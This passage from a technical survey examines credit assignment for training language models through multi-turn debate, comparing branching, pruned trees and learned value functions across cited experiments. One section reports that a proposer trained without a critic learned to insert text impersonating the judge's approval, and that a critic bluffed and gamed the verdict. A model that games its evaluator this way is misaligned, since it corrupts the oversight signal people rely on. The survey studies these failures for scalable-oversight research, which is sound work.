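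For training, it is usually better to run continuations from new alternative messages than to run more from the same message. A repeat reduces the noise in one message's score, but a new alternative provides an equally independent verdict and another sample of what the player might write, which the gradient has to average over anyway. Running several continuations per message is useful when messages take a lot of compute to generate, or when the trainer needs to rank two particular messages correctly.

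### What a shared prefix removes

With one continuation per alternative, branching does not reduce the noise from later turns, which also affects whole-debate credit. It improves on whole-debate credit by using a baseline specific to the prefix, the turns before the branch.

In the small debate, this baseline removes the 0.04 of variance that the critique adds to the reply's credit. With eight votes per debate, that is nearly half of the total variance, so removing upstream noise matters more once the trainer has reduced the noise from the judge.

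The gain can be larger for critiques in complete debates, where each debate on a question starts with a different solution. Suppose the critic wins 80% of debates about wrong solutions and 20% of debates about correct ones, and half of the solutions are wrong. This difference in win rates contributes 0.09 to the variance of the debate outcome. Under whole-debate credit, critics who faced wrong solutions therefore get positive weights for whatever they wrote. Branching removes all of this variance because it compares critiques of the same solution.

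In *RTPO*, a method for training single models that use tools over several turns, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected error from estimating a turn's advantage by comparing runs with different prefixes. For a group of *G* runs, it is $(1 - 1/G)(V(h) - \mu)$, where $V(h)$ is the expected return from prefix $h$ and $\mu$ is the average return over all runs. They call this a bias, and it does bias the estimate of the turn's advantage. But the error depends only on the prefix, so like any other baseline it affects the variance of the gradient and not its average.

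### Full trees, single branches and pruned trees

A trainer has to decide where to branch the debate, and the compute required depends heavily on that choice. The table assumes a three-turn debate (solution, critique, rebuttal), eight alternatives wherever the debate branches, and eight votes on each finished debate.

| Design | Finished debates | Messages written | Judge votes | Messages that receive gradient |
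|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-debate credit, no branching | 8 | 24 | 64 | all 24 |
| Full tree | 512 | 584 | 4,096 | all 584 |
| One random branching turn | 8 | 17 on average | 64 | the 8 alternatives |
| Pruned tree, with every candidate played out | 24 | 48 | 192 | the 24 candidates |
| Branches at every turn of one debate | 25 | 51 | 192 | the 24 alternatives |

In a full tree, every solution gets eight critiques and every critique gets eight rebuttals. *MALT* (Motwani, Smith and colleagues, 2024) builds this kind of tree for a cooperative pipeline, in which one model proposes a solution, another checks it and another revises it. It takes *n* samples at each step and compares the resulting *n*³ final answers per question with the correct answer. The value of each check is the share of its revisions that are correct, and the value of each solution is the average over its checks. The paper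 calls this value iteration, a term that usually means backing up the value of the best action. Its averages instead estimate the expected result if the current models continue as usual, which is the quantity required for credit assignment.

The 64 debates that descend from one solution are less informative than 64 independent debates, because each group of eight shares a critique. If the small debate describes what follows the solution, 64 independent debates with one vote each would estimate the solution's value with a variance of 0.24/64 = 0.00375. The variance from the tree is 0.0081, about what 30 independent debates would give. A full tree also contains 512 rebuttals but only eight solutions, so if every message has equal weight, rebuttals account for 88% of the update. Averaging within each turn before adding the turns together corrects this.

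Branching at one random turn takes much less compute. Kenton and colleagues call their version "prefix-then-diverge". For each question, the trainer picks a turn uniformly at random, and the current model plays the debate up to that turn once to produce the prefix. The model then writes several independent messages for the chosen turn, and each continues to its own verdict with one sample of every later turn. Only the alternative messages at the chosen turn receive gradient. The prefix and the later turns provide their context and result.

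Branching at one turn discards usable data. When the branch is at the solution, the critiques that follow also receive verdicts, but each responds to a different solution, so there is no alternative critique to compare it with. Every turn is still trained over many questions. In a two-turn debate, half of the questions train the solution and half train the critique. With a rebuttal added, a third of the questions train each turn. Because the current model writes the prefixes, the average update in the three-turn debate points in the same direction as the full policy gradient but is one third as long.

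A pruned tree branches at every turn but keeps only one candidate each time. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses this design in AT-GRPO, a training method for cooperating models such as a programmer and a tester. At each turn, each model writes four candidates from the same context. Each candidate immediately receives a reward that combines the team's success with the model's own subtask, and the trainer compares that reward with the group average. The candidate with the highest reward joins the shared history, but the trainer uses all four to update the model.

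AT-GRPO therefore compares a candidate's immediate reward with those of its rivals and does not try to measure the candidate's effect on later turns. A programmer can run unit tests after every turn, but a debate has no verdict until the end. To use the same design with final verdicts, a trainer has to continue the debate to its end from every candidate, which accounts for the 24 debates in the table.

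Li and colleagues branch from a single complete run, starting at the last turn and moving backwards. At each turn they restore the saved state, sample alternatives, play them to the end and update the model before moving to the previous turn. The original run supplies the starting points and receives no gradient. Alternatives at an early turn are played out by a model that has already improved at the later turns, so the estimated return is for this newer model. They subtract the mean return of all the alternatives from each alternative's return. Because that mean includes the alternative being scored, the difference shrinks slightly, which a leave-one-out mean would avoid.

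They also prove that the backward order leads to an optimal policy, but the proof assumes that later turns stay fixed while earlier ones learn. A single model that writes every turn breaks this assumption, because updating it on the critique also changes how it writes rebuttals. In a debate, the later turns also include the opponent's, which the trainer has just made better at defeating the player.

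Li and colleagues tested the backward method on mathematics and question answering with tools. Qwen3-8B averaged 61.7% over eight benchmarks when trained with this method and 53.7% when trained with GRPO, a gap of 8 points. The abstract's figure of a 21.5% improvement is the difference between two percentage gains over the untrained model. Part of the 8-point gap comes from matching the context during training to the context during play. To isolate the effect of credit assignment, they also gave every method the full history. Their method then averaged 79.1% on four mathematics benchmarks, and the best alternative averaged 78.2%. Two of those benchmarks have only 30 questions each, so a one-point lead is weak evidence.

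### Two branches per speech

Two years before the Google DeepMind experiments, Arnesen, Rein and Michael applied branching to adversarial debate in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model argued for opposite answers to questions about a short story. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, could see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Each debater gave an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech.

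For each debate, the trainer picks one side as the target and samples two speeches whenever that side speaks. The target's two openings create two versions of the debate, and its two second speeches in each version bring the total to four transcripts. The judge gives its confidence in the target's answer after each transcript. Each second speech is scored by the confidence for its transcript, and each opening by the average confidence for the two transcripts that contain it.

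Suppose the two transcripts that follow opening X end with confidences of 0.7 and 0.5, and the two that follow opening Y end with 0.6 and 0.2. Each opening's score is the average of its two confidences, so X scores 0.6 and Y scores 0.4. The tree yields three preference pairs: one between the openings, and one between the second speeches that follow each opening. X and Y face the same opening from the opponent, so if that speech is weak, it helps both, and much of its effect cancels when they are compared.

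Arnesen and colleagues train on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred message relative to the other. They set a target probability of $\sigma(7(C_1 - C_2))$ for preferring the first message, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the two scores, whereas the standard form uses only which message won. A difference of 0.2 gives a target of 0.80. Unlike the leave-one-out advantage, this target is biased when the scores are noisy. If the measured difference is equally likely to be 0.6 or −0.2, it averages 0.2, but the targets are 0.99 and 0.20, which average 0.59 rather than 0.80.

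They also tried the logarithm of the judge's confidence and its logit as rewards. Against the model trained on the plain confidence, the model trained on the logarithm won 41% of debates and the one trained on the logit won 42%. Both beat the standard version, which ignores the size of the difference. This is some evidence against logit rewards like those in Anthropic's earlier scheme.

Training ran for two rounds, each adding 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions. The debater's win rate against other checkpoints rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants, who argued without an opponent, also became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy did not improve with their skill.

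The experiment did not compare branching with any other form of credit assignment, and it may have been poorly suited to detecting a difference. Judges were just as accurate after one-turn debates as after two-turn debates, and Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that refutations affected the verdict. Two of the three pairs in every tree compare second speeches, so if those speeches rarely affect the verdict, most of the preference data measures small effects.

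### Debate training at Google DeepMind

Kenton and colleagues used their prefix-then-diverge procedure to train a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. They trained on half of the problems and used the other half for validation. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own, slightly more than the untrained debater, but the debater soon surpassed it during training.

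They compared three kinds of training. In the baseline, the judge voted on the proposer's solution alone. In debate, a critique came before the vote, and the players received the usual *r* and 1 − *r*. In the third, a program compared the proposer's final answer with the reference answer, which gave an approximate upper limit for the other two. The baseline and debate rewards did not use reference answers.

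| Training signal | Runs | Peak validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Program checks the final answer | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the reference answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they note that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The four debate runs also used different word limits and prompts. The gain of two percentage points is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

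The larger difference appeared after accuracy peaked. The baseline proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, whereas accuracy under debate stayed close to its peak. This matters because a trainer without reference answers cannot see the peak and would have to guess when to stop.

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is correct and around 0 if verdicts are unrelated to correctness. Accuracy can be high even if the judge cannot tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. For example, a judge that accepts every solution is right 75% of the time when 75% of solutions are correct. The coefficient fell steadily in the baseline and stayed stable for much longer in debate.

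Transcripts show how the baseline's judge failed. The proposer learned to add commentary that impersonated the judge or an approving critic, such as an assurance that the logic was sound. About 90% of its solutions contained such commentary by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 over training. With a critic present, the proposer did not develop these habits late in training, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

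Kenton and colleagues tested whether the players had stopped learning by matching proposers and critics from slightly different points in training. A stable win rate in self-play isn't enough evidence that learning has stopped, because both players may be improving at the same speed. The critic clearly improved for roughly the first quarter of training and the proposer for the first 40%, after which neither improved consistently.

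A further experiment weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its explanation to under 50 words, so that it could hardly solve problems itself. Adding turns clearly helped this weaker judge. It stayed most reliable in debates with a solution, critique and rebuttal, less reliable without the rebuttal, and least reliable with the solution alone. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, accuracy nearly matched that of two-turn debate with the standard judge. Preliminary experiments with the standard judge found no benefit from a rebuttal.

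The proposer argued carelessly in its rebuttals, answering the critic's bluffs with capital letters and accusations of its own. Yet the judge focused more on the mathematics than it did after two turns, and the proposer's first solutions were better. Since only the first solution matters after training, Kenton and colleagues count this as tentative support for extra turns.

All of these results depend on word limits for critiques and rebuttals. The main runs used limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty proportional to any excess, and reached similar accuracy. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed without limits. They suggest that the critic has a natural advantage because it can adapt to the solution, while the proposer has to prepare for any possible critique. A short limit also prevents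 the critic from explaining a subtle error properly, and the experiments did not measure this effect.

To find out why the critic's reward stopped rising early, Kenton and colleagues ran a separate test in which they kept the solutions fixed and trained only the critic, using reference answers. The critic learned reasonably well to classify solutions as correct or incorrect, but it was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the right verdict. They suspect that the judge is either too noisy or too stubborn. More votes or continuations would help with noise. But if the judge rarely changes its verdict, even an excellent critique has only a small advantage, and estimating that advantage more precisely would not make it larger.

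These results don't isolate the effect of branching, because every debate run used prefix-then-diverge, and Kenton and colleagues did not train the same players with whole-debate credit. The two methods are identical in the single-turn baseline, where the solutions being compared already share a prefix, the question. Apart from the critic, debate also differed from the baseline in two ways. It used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solution. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show how quickly a baseline with the lower rate would learn to fool the judge. Slower learning could explain part of the delay in the judge's decline. It is a less natural explanation for the higher peak, although a lower learning rate can sometimes produce one.

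Wells and colleagues used whole-debate credit and saw the judge get worse, while Kenton and colleagues used branching and saw no such decline. This comparison also can't settle whether the credit method made the difference, because the two groups used different models, problems, judges and limits on reasoning. Kenton and colleagues saw the critic dominate when they removed the word limits, and nothing in their account suggests that they changed the credit method between those runs.

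### Where selection introduces bias

A branched estimate is unbiased if it averages over the branches, but not if it credits the turn with its best result. In the small debate, the critic wins 20% of debates after conceding. If the trainer plays eight continuations of a concession and keeps the best, the concession scores a win 83% of the time, because one lucky verdict is enough. An objection, which wins 60% of debates, would score a win almost 100% of the time. The gap between the two critiques shrinks from 40 percentage points to 17, and more continuations would shrink it further.

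AT-GRPO's selection is less harmful. It compares each candidate with the average of its group, so choosing the best one afterwards does not distort the comparison, but it does change the prefixes on which the next player trains. Suppose the trainer accurately ranks four critiques in the small debate and keeps the best. It keeps an objection unless all four are concessions, so the proposer practises against objections in 94% of debates instead of 50%. The estimates at each prefix remain correct, but the proposer prepares for a stronger opponent than the current critic. A trainer may want that, but for an unbiased gradient of the current game, it should continue the debate from a candidate chosen at random.

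Zhao and colleagues report large gains over ordinary GRPO with the same cooperating models. With one shared Qwen3-8B model, success on the puzzle game Sokoban was 96%, compared with 30% for GRPO, and accuracy on the 2024 mathematics examination was 50%, compared with 33%. The result on a route-planning task was slightly lower, at 93% compared with 96%. The comparison changes the grouping, sampling and selection of candidates at once, so it does not show how much each contributed. All of these tasks have automatic checks, and none has an opponent.

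Motwani and colleagues get unbiased averages from their tree, but they then label every message with a value above 0.5 as good and every other message as bad. They fine-tune all three models on the good messages, and also train the checking and revising models on pairs of good and bad ones. A message with a value of 0.51 therefore gets the same label as one with 0.95, and two checks with values of 0.6 and 0.9 never form a pair because both are good.

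In a debate, this threshold would remove much of the signal for the losing player. If a critic wins 40% of debates after a strong objection and 10% after a weak one, the difference is useful for training, but accurate values put both objections below the threshold. Noisy values also cause mistakes. With three continuations and one vote each, an objection in the small debate crosses the threshold 65% of the time and a concession 10% of the time. Comparing one objection with one concession gives the right pair in 58% of cases, a reversed pair in 4%, and no pair in the rest.

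The complete method improved accuracy on MATH by 16% relative to a single untrained model. The method also uses specialised roles and a majority vote over three runs of the pipeline, so this result does not measure how much the tree contributed.

In *ACC-Debate*, Estornell, Yao and colleagues (2024) train two models to cooperate, one answering and the other giving feedback. To evaluate a message, they simulate the rest of the discussion and estimate the probability that the final answer will be correct. Because ordinary sampling may rarely produce good alternatives, they show the models the correct answer and ask for a message that supports it, then do the same with a wrong answer. They add a pair of messages to the training data only if the prompted message changes the estimated probability of success by more than a threshold.

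This introduces bias in two places. The prompted messages do not come from the model's own distribution, so their average success is not the value of the prefix, and the model learns from messages it might never write without the prompt. The threshold also selects pairs whose estimates differ by chance. Suppose an ordinary message and a prompted one each lead to the correct answer half the time, and the trainer plays one continuation of each. In a quarter of cases the prompted message succeeds and the ordinary one fails, so their estimated values differ as much as possible even though the messages are equally good. The trained model pairs did well on most benchmarks, with Llama 3 rising from 81% to 89% on yes-or-no reading questions, but Gemma 2 fell from 58% to 51% on a broad multiple-choice test. The method also needs the correct answer to every training question, which debate before a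 judge is supposed to make unnecessary.

A trainer who needs to select pairs can avoid rewarding luck by using one set of continuations to choose them and a fresh set to score them. In the example with two equally good messages, the fresh scores would be equal on average. This method doubles the number of continuations for the selected pairs, and it does not address the problem of messages that the model would not have written itself.

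## Learning a value function for unfinished debates

Branching estimates the value of a prefix by playing new continuations from it, which the trainer has to repeat for every prefix. The trainer can instead fit a value function to finished debates, then use it to estimate the value of any prefix without generating more messages or collecting more votes.

### Training the predictor

Whole-debate training already produces the data needed to train the value function. Each finished three-turn debate contains three unfinished ones: the question alone, the question with the solution, and the question with the solution and critique. The training target for all three is the proposer's final reward *r*.

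The value network is usually a copy of a language model with a new last layer, which outputs one number instead of probabilities for the next word. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, give the standard loss, which is the squared difference between the prediction and the observed return. For a debate of *T* turns it is

$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{2}\left(\hat V_\phi(h_t) - r\right)^2\right]$$

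where $\phi$ stands for the network's parameters. The prediction with the lowest expected loss is the average reward after that prefix, which is the definition of its value. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, has the same minimum and also works with vote shares.

One value network can serve both players, because their rewards add up to 1 and the critic's value is therefore 1 minus the proposer's. Two separate networks could give inconsistent values, such as a 70% chance of winning for each player. The values no longer have to add up to 1 if rewards include a penalty, such as the one Kenton and colleagues applied to messages over the word limit. The trainer can still use a single network if it predicts only the verdict and the trainer charges each penalty to the message that incurred it. This ignores any effect that a message has on the length of later ones.

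The size of the loss is a poor measure of how good the predictions are, because most of it comes from the unavoidable uncertainty of a single verdict. In the small debate, the proposer wins 40% of the time after an objection. Predicting 0.4 gives an average squared error of 0.24, and predicting 0.7 gives 0.33.

Researchers often report explained variance instead, the share of the variance in returns that the predictions account for, but it can mislead too. In the small debate, a perfect value function evaluated after the critique explains only 17% of the variance with one vote per debate, or 46% with eight votes. In the earlier example, where the proposer wins 90% of debates on half of the questions and 30% on the other half, a network whose only input is the question explains 37.5% of the variance. Its prediction never changes during a debate, so it contains no information about which turn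 helped.

### From predictions to credit

Suppose a player speaks *n* times in a debate, and let $s_k$ be the prefix before its *k*-th turn. Between $s_k$ and $s_{k+1}$ come the player's own message and the opponent's reply. Both belong to the same transition, since the reply is part of the player's environment. The one-step error is the change in the prediction across that transition:

$$\hat\delta_k = \hat V_p(s_{k+1}) - \hat V_p(s_k) \;\text{ for } k<n, \qquad \hat\delta_n = G - \hat V_p(s_n)$$

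Generalised advantage estimation, which Schulman and colleagues analysed and named, adds up these errors from the current turn to the end. It multiplies each later error by a further factor of $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1:

$$\hat A_k = \sum_{l=0}^{n-k} \lambda^l\, \hat\delta_{k+l}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave $G - \hat V_p(s_k)$, the actual return minus a baseline. With $\lambda = 0$, only the first error remains, so the verdict affects the credit only for the player's last turn.

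The full formula also has a discount factor, $\gamma$, which reduces the weight of later rewards. Schulman and colleagues point out that $\gamma$ below 1 biases the gradient even when the value function is exact, while $\lambda$ below 1 does so only when the value function is wrong. There is no obvious need for a discount in a debate, since the verdict arrives after a few turns, so $\gamma$ is 1 here.

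In a debate with a solution, a critique and a rebuttal, $\lambda$ affects only the credit for the solution. The critique is the critic's only turn and the rebuttal is the proposer's last, so both get the return minus the baseline whatever the value of $\lambda$. To bootstrap the critique, the trainer has to read the prediction immediately after it and treat the rebuttal as a separate step. The critic's estimate is then

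$$\hat A = (1-\lambda)\,\hat V_c(h_3) + \lambda\, G - \hat V_c(h_2)$$

where $h_2$ is the prefix before the critique and $h_3$ includes it. The first two terms are a weighted average of the predicted result and the actual one, so $\lambda$ is simply the weight on the actual verdict.

The effect of $\lambda$ depends on the length of a step. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) applies the formula to individual tokens and adds each turn's reward at the turn's last token. If $\lambda$ is 0.95 and a message has 500 tokens, the error at the end of the message has a weight of about 10⁻¹¹ at the first token, so that token's credit depends almost entirely on the value function's predictions. If each step is a whole turn, the same $\lambda$ gives an error two turns later a weight of 0.90.

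### The effect of one wrong prediction

Suppose the value function for the small debate is exact except after an objection, where it predicts a 0.7 chance that the proposer wins instead of 0.4. The critic's predicted chance is then 0.3 instead of 0.6. The critic's value before it speaks is 0.4, so full bootstrapping credits an objection with 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 instead of +0.2.

| $\lambda$ | Average credit for objecting, exact values | Average credit for objecting, wrong prediction | Variance |
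|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.20 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.20 | +0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | +0.20 | +0.17 | 0.19 |
| 1 | +0.20 | +0.20 | 0.24 |

The bias is −0.3 × (1 − $\lambda$), and the variance is $\lambda^2$ times the variance of the verdict after an objection. For a single debate, the sum of squared bias and variance is lowest when $\lambda$ is about 0.27. For the average of 100 objections, it is lowest when $\lambda$ is about 0.97, because averaging reduces the variance but not the bias. A high $\lambda$ is therefore better for large batches, unless the value function is very accurate.

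Although objecting gets negative credit in this example, conceding gets even less (−0.2), so training still shifts the critic towards objecting. But the average gradient falls from 0.1 to 0.025. If the value function predicted 0.9 for the proposer after an objection, conceding would look better than objecting, and training would wrongly shift the critic towards conceding.

Only an error in the prediction after the turn can cause this problem. The prediction before the turn is a baseline, so an error in it changes the credit for objecting and for conceding by the same amount.

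When the value function is used only as a baseline, the critic's credit is the verdict minus 0.4, which still averages +0.2 for an objection. The wrong prediction of 0.7 now affects only the proposer's reply, where it is the baseline. Answering gets an average weight of 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 and evading gets 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5. Both are negative, but they still differ by 0.4, so the gradient is correct on average. The wrong baseline does add variance. If a parameter like the critic's controls the choice between answering and evading, the variance of one debate's gradient estimate rises from 0.05 to 0.0725, so the trainer needs 45% more debates for the same precision. With no baseline, the variance would be 0.09.

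A poor baseline adds noise to the gradient but doesn't bias it, provided that the baseline doesn't depend on the turn being credited. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), on self-play in social games, blurs this distinction when it attributes biased gradients to a single baseline for both roles. The baseline does depend on the credited turn if the trainer fits the value network to a batch of debates and then uses it as the baseline for the same batch, because each debate's verdict then affects its own baseline. In the extreme case, the network memorises the verdicts, every difference between verdict and baseline is zero, and the players learn nothing.

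A predicted value can also supplement a group mean. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, trained language models by self-play on hundreds of variants of two-player games. They played each variant five times per training step, too few for a reliable mean. Their baseline therefore combines the average of the other plays, $\bar y$, with a prediction *m* that they fitted to earlier batches from all the games:

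$$b = \frac{(K-1)\,\bar y + \kappa\, m}{(K-1) + \kappa}$$

Here *K* is the number of plays, and the best $\kappa$ is the variance of a single result divided by the prediction's mean squared error. The prediction counts as $\kappa$ extra plays. If the verdict variance is 0.24, a prediction with a typical error of 0.1 counts as 24 extra plays, and one with a typical error of 0.3 counts as fewer than three.

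The GameSmith baseline also includes a score for the current position, which the game's code calculates without any training. Li and colleagues note that the gradient stays unbiased however inaccurate this score is. Across four models, their method beat the running average for each game and role by 0.5 to 2.2 points on a set of 13 reasoning benchmarks. The comparison changed the whole baseline at once, so it does not show how much the position score contributed.

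### Stale values in self-play

A value function predicts results between particular players, and in self-play those players keep changing. Suppose the proposer discovers a strong answer to the usual objection, and the critic's chance of winning with that objection drops from 0.6 to 0.1. The critic's chance of winning after a concession is still 0.2, so it should now concede more often. A value function trained on earlier debates still predicts 0.6 for the objection and gives it an advantage of +0.2, although its true advantage is −0.05.

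The verdicts reflect the change immediately. If the value function is only a baseline, the critic learns from the verdicts that the objection has stopped working, and the outdated predictions add some variance. With full bootstrapping, the critic keeps learning to object until the value network's predictions also reflect the change.

The players' own gradients can also go out of date. *DARC* (2026) proves this for a simple model of self-play in which one player writes questions and the other solves them. A single update to the solver can reverse the direction in which the questioner should move, even with exact gradients and small learning rates. A value function adds a further delay because its estimates also lag behind the players.

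More training helps the value network keep up. In experiments with hidden-information versions of tic-tac-toe, Hex and liar's dice, *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the number of passes the value network made over each batch from one to eight. More passes gave more accurate values and steadier play, and the main experiments used four to balance these gains against compute. These games have far fewer possible positions than a debate, in which the network rarely sees the same prefix twice.

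Slowing the opponent's change, for instance by training against saved copies from earlier in the run, would give the value network more time, but it can make the player weaker. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a card game, an agent that trained against its current self won 90.1% of games in one evaluation, while an agent that trained against saved copies won 88.7%. The first agent also did slightly better in the two other evaluations. The study's explanation is that old opponents make mistakes that the agent has already learned to beat. The greater variety of opponents might have helped in a longer training run.

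A trainer can train the value function on either the actual verdict or a mixture of the verdict and later predictions, weighted by $\lambda$. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that on a 9 × 9 Go board, an intermediate $\lambda$ gave targets with a lower sum of squared bias and variance than the final result alone. Mixed targets are riskier when the opponent is changing, because they carry errors back to earlier prefixes. In the small debate, the value function might wrongly predict 0.7 after an objection. If the target for the previous prefix comes only from that prediction and the one after a concession, the prefix's value becomes 0.75 instead of 0.6. Because debates are so short, the verdict alone is probably the better target.

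### Persuasive text

A value function estimates who will win, so it reflects the judge's weaknesses even when its predictions are accurate. If a bluff fools the judge and wins 80% of debates, a prediction of 0.8 is correct.

The value function can also overrate a misleading solution that the full debate would reject. Kenton and colleagues found that without a critic, their proposer learned to add comments that imitated a judge's approval. A value network trained on examples where such comments succeeded might give a high value to any solution that contained them. If a critic then exposes the trick and the proposer loses, credit based on the verdict penalises the solution, but a bootstrapped estimate taken immediately after the solution rewards it because it does not use the verdict.

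Training also favors messages that the value function overrates. If eight critiques are equally good and the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, the highest prediction is too high by 0.14 on average. Training then makes the critic more likely to write messages like the one with the highest prediction, including any feature that led the value function to overrate it.

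In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026), a single model learned to produce answers that a frozen value network rated highly. The ratings on the training batch rose from about 3 to over 80 on the network's scale, while the true success rate fell from 78% to 0%. Training the value network on more data beforehand did not prevent the collapse, but updating it after every step of the model's training did. The model learned from the value network's gradient, which makes the network's flaws easier to find than scores for complete messages do. Debate training that uses such scores will probably run into the same problem, but more slowly.

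### Value networks against continuations in mathematics

The most direct test of value networks comes from mathematics, where each model worked without an opponent. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They compared two methods that differ only in how they estimate values. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, trains a value network alongside the model. VinePPO instead estimates values by averaging the results of nine continuations from each reasoning step.

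To compare the accuracy of the value network and VinePPO, Kazemnejad and colleagues ran 256 continuations from each step of sampled solutions and took the average result as the true value, with a standard error of at most 0.03. For the larger model on MATH, the value network's average error was 0.11, and VinePPO's was 0.03. The network was less accurate towards the end of a solution. They suspect that early steps resemble the training data closely enough for the network to rely on memorization, while later steps are more varied.

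They then sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether each method gave the best step the highest value. For most of the training run, the value network did little better than chance, even though its explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which would normally suggest a well-trained network. It could probably distinguish easy problems from hard ones, which accounts for much of the variance but doesn't help in choosing between two steps on the same problem.

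| Test accuracy (%) | GRPO | PPO with a value network | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath, GSM8K | 44.6 | 50.1 | 53.4 |
| RhoMath, MATH | 17.8 | 18.1 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeekMath, GSM8K | 74.8 | 78.9 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeekMath, MATH | 36.4 | 42.8 | 46.0 |

Continuations did best in every comparison, but PPO also beat GRPO every time, despite its poor value network. The value errors are consistent with this order. GRPO's group mean, treated as a prediction for every step, has an average error of 0.15, compared with 0.11 for PPO's network. A network that can't rank alternatives can therefore still be a better baseline than the group mean. Other differences may also contribute to the gap in accuracy, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and PPO's settings were tuned more extensively.

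Generating continuations made each training step up to two times slower for the larger model and up to five times slower for the smaller one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy on MATH 1.5 times faster with the larger model and 3 times faster with the smaller one. Even with one continuation per reasoning step, the smaller model scored 19.9% on MATH, compared with 18.1% with the value network. In a debate, each continuation also includes the opponent's messages and the judge's votes, so VinePPO would probably save less time.

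The ranking test was hard because most reasoning steps barely changed the chance of a correct answer. Debate turns may differ more in value. An average error of 0.11 would be small enough to distinguish objecting from conceding in the small debate, where the critic's values are 0.6 and 0.2, but not to choose between two objections with values of 0.60 and 0.55.

### A value model that sees the reference solution

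A value function can use information hidden from the players, such as a reference answer, because it only provides training signals. The reference answer also doesn't bias a baseline, because it has no influence on the player's next message once the prefix is fixed.

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang et al., 2025) tested this idea on a cooperative task. An agent, Llama 3.1 8B, had to write a Python function from a vague description and could ask a simulated person for details for up to ten rounds. It succeeded if its code passed ten hidden tests. The training data were 15,000 recorded conversations.

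The value model, also based on Llama 3.1 8B, took the reference code and the conversation as input and directly estimated the advantage of each of the agent's turns. It learned from pairs of conversations about the same task, one more successful than the other. At each turn, Zhou and colleagues sampled 16 possible messages, scored them with the value model, and trained the agent to prefer a message from the top half to one from the bottom half. They relied on the value model's scores alone for this step, without continuing the conversations to see their outcomes.

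| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Preferences between whole conversations, no credit for single turns | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |
| SWEET-RL with a new output layer that predicts a number | 36.2% |
| SWEET-RL without the reference code | 31.2% |

The standard form of SWEET-RL calculates its score from the word probabilities that a language model already produces, which worked better than adding a new output layer. Zhou and colleagues also trained an ordinary value function that was given the reference code and predicted the chance of success. When they used it to choose among sampled messages, it did worse than the SWEET-RL scores. They conclude that a new output layer generalises poorly from limited data. The version with the new layer still scored 1.8 points higher than the method that assigns no credit to individual turns, but that gap is within sampling error for 1,000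 test tasks.

The bottom row matters most for debate because it shows that, without the reference code, the value model did worse than using no turn-level credit. Debate is meant for questions on which the trainer has no reference answer, so a reference would be available only on practice questions. Even on those, it might help less than it did with code, because a hidden test depends only on the code, while a judge's verdict also depends on how the arguments sound.

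SWEET-RL's results depended heavily on the amount of data. With 3,000 conversations, it reached 27.6%, below the whole-conversation method's 30.6%. With 9,000, it reached 41.6%, while the whole-conversation method reached only 30.9%. Zhou and colleagues used a fixed set of recordings, so their value model had time to learn from old data. In self-play, the players change during training, so the oldest of several thousand debates may no longer reflect how they argue.

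The value model also divides each message's score by its number of tokens to correct for length. When Zhou and colleagues removed this step, the agent's messages became shorter and shorter, and its success rate fell to 3.6%.

### Separate values for turns and tokens

The results are better for agents that act in simulated environments. *Turn-PPO* (2025) trains a value network to predict once per turn instead of once per token. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does both, with one network output that estimates the value before each response and another that estimates it before each token. It gives no credit to the tokens in the environment's reply, which comes between two responses as the opponent's message would in a debate.

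The trainer gives each token the advantage of the whole response plus a correction for that token. The corrections average zero within each response, so they shift credit between parts of a message without changing its total. In a debate, this could give more credit to a valid objection than to the bluster around it. The turn-level estimates use $\lambda = 0.95$ and a discount of 0.95. The token-level estimates use 1 for both, so every token in a response has the same return. Subtracting the response's average therefore cancels the return, and the corrections depend entirely on the network's predictions.

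Chen and colleagues tested the method on household tasks, online shopping, science experiments and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They ran all of the following methods on two versions of Sokoban themselves, one that gives a reward only for solving the puzzle and one that also gives rewards along the way.

| Sokoban success rate | Reward at the end only | Additional rewards |
|---|---|---|
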